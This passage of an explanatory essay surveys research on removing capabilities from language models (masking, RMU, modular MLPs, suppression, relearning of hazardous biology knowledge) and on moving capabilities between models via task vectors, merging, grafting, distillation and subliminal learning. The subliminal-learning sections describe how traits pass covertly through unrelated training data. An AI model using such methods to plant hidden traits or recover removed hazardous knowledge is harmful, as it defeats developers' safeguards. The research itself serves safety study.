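They also tested *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), a standard method that trains a finished model to scramble its representations of unwanted material. The RMU model needed only 13 million tokens to relearn the material. The filtered models, which never trained on biology articles and served as controls, needed six to seven times as many, and the model with deleted weights relearned about as slowly as they did. RMU therefore left much of the capability in the weights.

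Shilov and colleagues checked whether general damage could explain the slow relearning, since their model had slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered ones. They repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, whose general knowledge was equally poor. Selective masking still did about as well as the weak filter, but the masked model's biology loss fell faster at first. The researchers take this to mean that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

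The negative penalties in the table mean the filtered models did better on general knowledge than the model trained on everything. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the steps not used on biology went to other subjects. This is a mild, practical example of how a retrained model differs from the original in more than the removed capability.

The paper's appendix shows that the model was already poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. The reserved weights were too few, or too isolated, for the model to learn the subject well. Much of the final effect therefore came from biology the model had never learned, rather than from the deletion. With more reserved weights and less strict masking, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after it. That version is better evidence that a capability the model really had can be removed, although it removes somewhat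 less of it.

To measure how much unlabelled text gets past the masking, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and removed the Spanish. They define

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do as well / unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, and the final model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these numbers, the leakage, was about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although the number of reserved heads and neurons per layer stayed the same. If this continued, large models would tolerate worse labels, but 64 million weights is tiny by current standards.

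### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account of Anthropic's "off switch". Its extra neurons form a small MLP for each subject in every layer. Text on a subject always trains that subject's MLP. It can also train the shared weights, and did so in half of the batches in the experiments on virology and other real subjects. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, filtering a subject out of the training data and deleting its MLP each had a larger effect on performance on that subject.

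Their method also deals with the weakness of the Wikipedia model. In an experiment on children's stories, the model with a topic's MLP switched on did as well on that topic as an ordinary model would after 95% of its training, compared with 96% for separately trained models that had seen the topic. So the model had learned the topic almost normally, and switching off the MLP still made it much worse at that topic.

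Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens per subject, after which models with deleted MLPs had recovered about as little as filtered ones. The researchers expect partial recovery with much more data, even in filtered models.

These methods must be used from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to do something similar with models that are already trained. They use *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a *router* picks a few of them for each token. They copy the experts that the model uses more on hazardous text than on ordinary text. They then continue training so that hazardous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the original experts. Finally, they delete the copies.

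In a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, the deletion lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, by 48.4 percentage points, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge changed by less than three points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary training, the WMDP biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With RMU, the best of nine other unlearning methods, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

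That is a large difference, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, in Jin and colleagues' procedure, developers do the further training with the extra experts attached and delete them afterwards, so those experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return. The figure is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when someone trains the reduced model. Second, the procedure ends with a light use of RMU on the remaining weights, because the deletion doesn't remove everything, so some of the low score may be due to suppression.

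### Harder to teach than a model that never learned

One might expect a model that never acquired a capability to be the slowest to learn it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show that a model can be slower still. They trained language models of up to a billion weights on text from which they had filtered medical documents. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of those documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text each model needed to match an unfiltered one:

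| Model with a billion weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Documents filtered out | 0.10 million |
| Documents filtered out, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Tokens filtered out | 0.23 million |
| Documents filtered out, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much text as the filtered one. The factor was only three in the smallest models, so the effect grew with scale. General performance suffered little, though the model was somewhat worse at biology questions than after filtering alone.

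The removal went too far by the retraining standard, because this model differs from one that never saw the data. A developer who wants to prevent misuse may prefer it for that reason. But the difference means that slow relearning doesn't show that a model is like one that never acquired the capability.

The absolute numbers are also small. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the text in the model's pretraining. The filtered model needed only 100,000, while the much smaller filtered models of Wikipedia needed at least 85 million. I suspect style is part of the explanation. A model trained on few medical papers can quickly improve its predictions by learning how such papers are written, whereas Wikipedia's biology articles are written much like its other articles. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by including scientific papers on other subjects in the general training data. We therefore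 can't directly compare token counts from different relearning tests, and only the ratio to a control in the same experiment is informative.

### What remains untested

The largest models trained from scratch in these experiments have 5 billion weights, about a seventy-fifth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model. Nobody has reported leakage measurements for selective masking in models with more than 64 million weights. The experiments with reserved weights also measured how well models predict text, not what they can help someone do. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model whose weights lack the knowledge could still apply it if a user supplied it in the prompt, as happens with models trained on filtered data.

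Biology, virology, medicine and Spanish each have their own texts, which a developer can label and then route or leave out. But capabilities such as reasoning and planning draw on text of every kind. It's unclear what removing them would mean under the retraining standard, because there is no particular set of examples to leave out when retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of unlearning. Their example is edge detection in images, which a network could learn from almost any photograph.

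## Whether a capability can be moved to other weights

Testing whether a capability can be moved takes two models, one that has the capability and one that is supposed to get it, whereas testing whether it can be removed takes only one. An experimenter can change the second model's weights directly, train it on the first model's outputs, or leave its weights alone and use the prompt to supply what it lacks.

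### Adding one model's changes to another

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and one can store the change separately from the model. The stored change is a *task vector*:

task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before fine-tuning

Ilharco and colleagues popularised this idea in 2023 under the name *task arithmetic*. Adding the vector to a model should give it what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting the vector should remove that. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes that such work usually assumes that all the models started from the same weights.

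The exclusive-or networks show why. Network A has neurons h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose fine-tuning changes the two outgoing weights from 1 and −2 to 0 and 1. The output is then just h₂, so the network computes "and", which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The task vector is −1 for the first outgoing weight, +3 for the second and 0 for everything else. We can add it to three networks that all compute exclusive-or:

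| Network | Outgoing weights before | Outgoing weights after | What it now computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −2 | 0, 1 | "and" |
| A with its neurons swapped | −2, 1 | −3, 4 | "or" |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | "only the second bit is 1" |

In the swapped copy, each entry of the vector changes the wrong neuron's outgoing weight, because the neurons have traded positions. If we swap the vector's two entries as well, the outgoing weights become 1 and 0, and the copy computes "and". This fix doesn't work for B, whose neurons are relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero for the input (1, 1), so no outgoing weights can make B output 1 there.

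Two models fine-tuned from the same starting model usually avoid both problems, because neurons in the same position started with the same function. This is probably why the K2 Team could merge five specialist models in a few minutes.

### Averaging and aligning

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. Averaging A and B weight by weight gives:

- h₁ = relu(x₁)
- h₂ = relu(x₂ − 0.5)
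- y = h₁ − 0.5h₂

This network is right for (0, 0) and (1, 0). But it outputs −0.25 for (0, 1), where the answer should be 1, and 0.75 for (1, 1), where it should be 0.

Averaging can fail even when two networks compute exactly the same function. The average of A and its swapped copy has two identical neurons, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), each with an outgoing weight of −0.5. Its output is never above zero, so it always answers 0. *Neuron alignment* fixes this case by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. This turns the swapped copy back into A, so the average is also A.

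Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed ways to do this for large networks. One method runs both networks on the same data and pairs up neurons with similar activations. Another compares the weights themselves. Finding the best order for every layer at once is intractable in general, so that method goes through the layers repeatedly and improves one at a time, usually finishing within minutes. They judged the result by the loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

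barrier = highest loss along the line − average loss of the two networks

Ainsworth and colleagues took two image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10 and reordered the neurons of one to match the other. This removed the barrier between them, which is the rise in loss along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. Nobody had done this before for that type of network. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, reordering reduced the barrier but didn't remove it. So separately trained networks sometimes arrive at much the same solution with the neurons in a different order. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier, though ordinary training doesn't seem to favour such solutions.

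A and B are a small example of two such solutions. Averaging them fails with either order of B's two neurons. The result is wrong for (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the original order, and for (1, 0) and (1, 1) after a swap. Rescaling the neurons still leaves at least one input wrong. Alignment can match neurons that do the same job, but A counts the ones in the input while B compares the two bits, so no neuron in B has a counterpart in A.

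Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained image classifiers on pictures with a small added box whose position indicated the correct class. These networks learned to rely on the box, while networks trained without boxes ignored it. Even after aligning the two kinds of network by reordering their units, the researchers found a barrier of high loss on the straight line between their weights, although a curved path with low loss was easy to find. They conclude that a barrier left after alignment means that two networks use different mechanisms. By "mechanism" they mean which features of the input a network relies on, which is less specific than the computation inside it. Alignment methods are also approximate, so a barrier may remain because the method missed an ordering that would have removed it.

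### Moving a few channels

*Grafting* means copying selected weights from one model into another, in the hope of moving one capability and disturbing little else. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with *channels*. A channel is one row of a weight matrix, and it produces one number in the layer's output. The receiving model was a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which had become worse at science questions in languages other than English and Chinese. The donor was the general version of the same model. They proceeded as follows:

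1. Run both models on the same science questions in a given language.
2. Rank the channels by how much their outputs differ between the models, averaged over the answers.
3. Keep the top-ranked channels, and pool them across languages.
4. In those rows only, add a fraction of the difference between the donor's weights and the receiver's.

The large differences were concentrated in a small share of the channels, typically under 5%. The transfer changed 4.73% of the weights:

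| Model | Science, nine languages | Mathematics, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | 25.5% | 78.0% |
| Receiver | 12.3% | 88.2% |
| Receiver with moved channels | 16.0% | 87.4% |
| Receiver, fine-tuned only | 16.7% | 81.2% |
| Receiver with moved channels, then fine-tuned | 19.2% | 85.0% |

Moving the channels closed a little over a quarter of the gap in science. Three other merging methods closed less of it, with scores of 13.0% to 13.4%. Moving the channels also made the later fine-tuning of all the weights more effective.

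It's less clear that scientific ability moved. The questions come from GPQA, a test with four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the donor does no better. The receiver's score of 12.3% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, and the moved channels may mainly have helped it to answer in the right language and form. The top channels also seem to depend more on the language than on the subject. The top 1% for science and for mathematics overlapped by 68% in English and by 81% in Arabic, but the top 1% for science in English and in Arabic overlapped by only 26%.

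Jin and colleagues also merged three specialists derived from LLaMA-2-13B, for mathematics, science and programming. The merged model averaged 41.8% on the three subjects, against 38.4% for the best specialist. Adding whole task vectors instead of selected channels reached 41.6%, so the selection made almost no difference. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the specialists diverging less from each other in training than the two Qwen models did.

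All these models share a pretrained ancestor. Several newer methods try to remove the need for a shared ancestor by first transforming the task vector to fit the receiving model. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) uses orthogonal transformations, which include rotations as well as reorderings, on image models with different pretraining. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) is meant to work even between models whose layers differ in width, without fine-tuning the receiving model. Any such method requires the receiving model to have something for the transformed vector to act on. In the "and" example, B's hidden layer had nothing suitable, because its neurons respond identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

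### Copying through outputs

Distillation avoids the problem of matching weights, because the student only has to match the teacher's outputs. In one version, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, just as it would train on any other text. In the other, it learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, by minimising

Σ p_teacher(token) × [log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)]

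If the teacher gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, and the student gives each 50%, the KL divergence is 0.37. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than its text, because a single sampled token would probably be "Paris", and the student would learn nothing about "Lyon" from it.

The student doesn't need the teacher's starting weights, size or architecture. It doesn't need the same tokenizer to learn from text either, though it needs some tokens in common with the teacher to learn from probabilities. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) therefore computed the loss only over the tokens on which the two tokenizers agree.

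A student can match its teacher on every training input and still use a different mechanism. Suppose A is the teacher, B is the student, and the training inputs are the four pairs of bits. B already matches A on all four, so the loss is zero and distillation won't change B's weights. If we add the input (0.5, 0.5), where A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, the loss is no longer zero. How much of the teacher's function the student learns depends on which inputs are used to compare them.

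### Learning from unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from training data that has no apparent connection to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then named owls as its favourite animal more often. This did not happen when the model that generated the numbers and the model trained on them came from different base models.

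Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats as the animal, using a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Training on numbers therefore doesn't by itself make a model choose cats more often.

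They also repeated an experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues in which a capability passes from one small network, the teacher, to another, the student. Each network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to recognise digits also changes its extra outputs, because both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layer. The student then learns to reproduce only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

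| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same starting weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.1% |
| Same starting weights, only the extra outputs' own weights trained | 8.4% |
| No distillation | 8.4% |

A network with one trainable weight, *w*, shows how this is possible. Its task output is *w* times the input, and its extra output is 2*w* times the input. A teacher and a student both start with *w* = 0.5. The teacher learns to triple its input, so its *w* becomes 3 and its extra output becomes 6 times the input. Matching that extra output brings the student's *w* to 3 as well, so the student can triple numbers without having trained on tripling. A student whose extra output is −2*w* times the input would instead match the teacher at *w* = −3. Its task output would then be −3 times the input,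 so it would copy the extra output perfectly without gaining the capability.

With many weights, the argument is about directions. Let Δ be the teacher's change from the common starting weights, and let J list how much each extra output responds to each weight. If the change is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference then gives

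student's step = η JᵀJΔ, and so Δ · (student's step) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

where η is a small positive number set by the learning rate. The student's step can't point away from the teacher's change. If the teacher got there by one small step that reduced its error on digits, the student's step reduces that error too, or at worst leaves it the same. With different starting weights, the outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to what the teacher learned, and the guarantee is gone.

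The guarantee doesn't strictly cover real training, which takes many steps. Li and colleagues argue that the other influences behave like noise and average out. In their measurements, the student's steps agreed with the digit task weakly but persistently.

### How much depends on a shared start

A shared start turns out to be a great help but not a strict requirement. Tang and colleagues used Pythia models of 160 million weights, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their pretraining data. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal was higher than that of *every* control student:

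| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Their median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four shares are well above chance, but the effect is tiny when nothing is shared. Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

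Much of the signal can be very simple. When Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random one, keeping only how often each number occurred, between 40% and 92% of the same-model transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student must share whatever structure links the trait to the numbers in the teacher. Starting from the same weights provides that structure. Pretraining on similar text might also provide a little of it, which would explain weak transfer between different models.

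Transfer between different models is stronger when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, partly because these can include a probability for "bear" even if the training text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss in one test with a student of a different size, almost none of the transfer remained.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen student a preference for wolves that showed in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues later found it after full fine-tuning in the much smaller Pythia, so the paper's title is too strong. But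 training on a related model's outputs clearly does not always produce subliminal learning.

### The same capability or only the same outputs

A liking for owls is a propensity rather than a new capability, since the student could already talk about owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's prompt mostly pushes the teacher's activations in one direction, and that the student learns to push its own in nearly the same direction. Undoing that push in the student removed more than half of the effect. On this account, the transfer is closer to adjusting how the student uses its existing abilities than to giving it a new one.

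Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, therefore tried a capability that no language model could have had beforehand. They generated a small network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a Qwen model on 50,000 examples to predict its outputs. The trained model, serving as the teacher, then continued lists of words and answered ordinary requests. They removed digits and anything related to the task from both the text and the probabilities that the student learned from.

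Predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. The teacher reached 0.92 and the student 0.38. The best linear formula reaches 0.27, so the student had learned something about the network's nonlinear behaviour. Since the network was random, training can't have merely elicited knowledge the student already had. The information must have come through the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words. A student trained on the words alone learned to answer with four numbers, but its R² was 0.00. Transfer was weaker with two other random networks.

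Their second task was counting letters, which the original model did correctly 27.3% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests reached 44.1%, or 59.8% when both models' fine-tuning was limited to the attention weights. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. Nemotron, a student with different pretraining, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

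The students were far less accurate than their teachers, so at best they have a weaker version of the capability. To test whether this capability extended beyond familiar inputs, Dubiński and colleagues compared the students with *steering vectors*, which are fixed lists of numbers added to the activations at one layer, here trained directly on the task.

| Test | Subliminal student | Steering vector |
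|---|---|---|
| Random network, ordinary inputs (R²) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Random network, inputs halfway between whole numbers (R²) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Random network, inputs written as words (R²) | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 (accuracy) | 59.8% | 48.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 (accuracy) | 11.1% | 0.0% |

On ordinary inputs, the student and the vector predict the random network about equally well, and the student counts letters somewhat better. On inputs unlike those the teacher and the vector trained on, the student keeps more of its accuracy in both tasks. It must have learned something that carries over to such inputs, which is a reason to credit it with part of the teacher's capability and not just some of its answers.

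These tests don't establish that the student has the teacher's mechanism, but a shared mechanism is more plausible here than in ordinary distillation, because the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and, by the argument above, its training moves it in the teacher's direction. One could check this by swapping activations between the two models and seeing whether the answers change as they would if the computations matched.

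### What a prompt or a tool can supply

A model can sometimes do a new task with its weights unchanged, because the prompt contains what it lacks. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the same two tasks. For the random network, the average error per number was:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Prompt that states the task and the answer format | 28.6 |
| Prompt that also describes the network's structure | 12.3 |
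| Prompt with 8 examples | 6.05 |
| Prompt with 128 examples | 5.59 |
| Always giving the average answer | 5.46 |
| Subliminal student | 3.73 |

The examples taught the model little beyond roughly how large the answers should be. On letter counting, the best instructions raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 29.8%, and examples lowered it.

Other prompts might do better. A prompt that listed all 420 weights of the random network would specify the function completely, but the language model would still have to carry out 384 multiplications for each answer. If it also had a tool that runs programs, a program could do the multiplications. The language model's weights would then only be needed to read the numbers, write a correct program, run it and report the result.

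The prompt or tool supplies the capability's *content*, but the weights still have to provide the ability to *use* it. We can test this by changing each part separately. If we alter one of the 420 numbers in the prompt, a model that relies on the prompt should change its answers to fit, while a model that has learned the function in its weights may go on answering as before. If we keep the prompt but replace the model's weights with random ones, the answers should become useless, however complete the prompt is.

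A model's ability to use content also has to come from training. For example, the model in which Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying would presumably struggle to look up a sum in a table in its prompt, even though the table contains every answer.

### Particular weights and any weights

A successful weight transfer is weaker evidence than it may seem that a capability doesn't depend on particular weights. A task vector or a grafted channel carries over some of the original numbers, so its success shows only that the capability can survive a change in the surrounding weights. In most of the experiments, the new surrounding weights were closely related to the original ones.

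Ordinary distillation is better evidence that a capability can be moved to other weights, because a student of a different size and architecture can't have the teacher's weights. If the student reliably succeeds at the same task, the capability didn't need those weights. Subliminal learning also trains the student only on the teacher's outputs, but it usually works well only if the student starts from nearly the same weights as the teacher. The same numbers or word lists that give one student a capability have almost no effect on a student with different starting weights, so this kind of transfer does depend on particular weights.

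Prompts and tools are relevant to whether a capability needs trained weights at all. A program that multiplies has no trained weights, and a system that includes it can multiply even if no part of the language model has learned to. But a model still has to process the prompt, and something has to call the tool with the right input. When a language model does either, it relies on trained weights.
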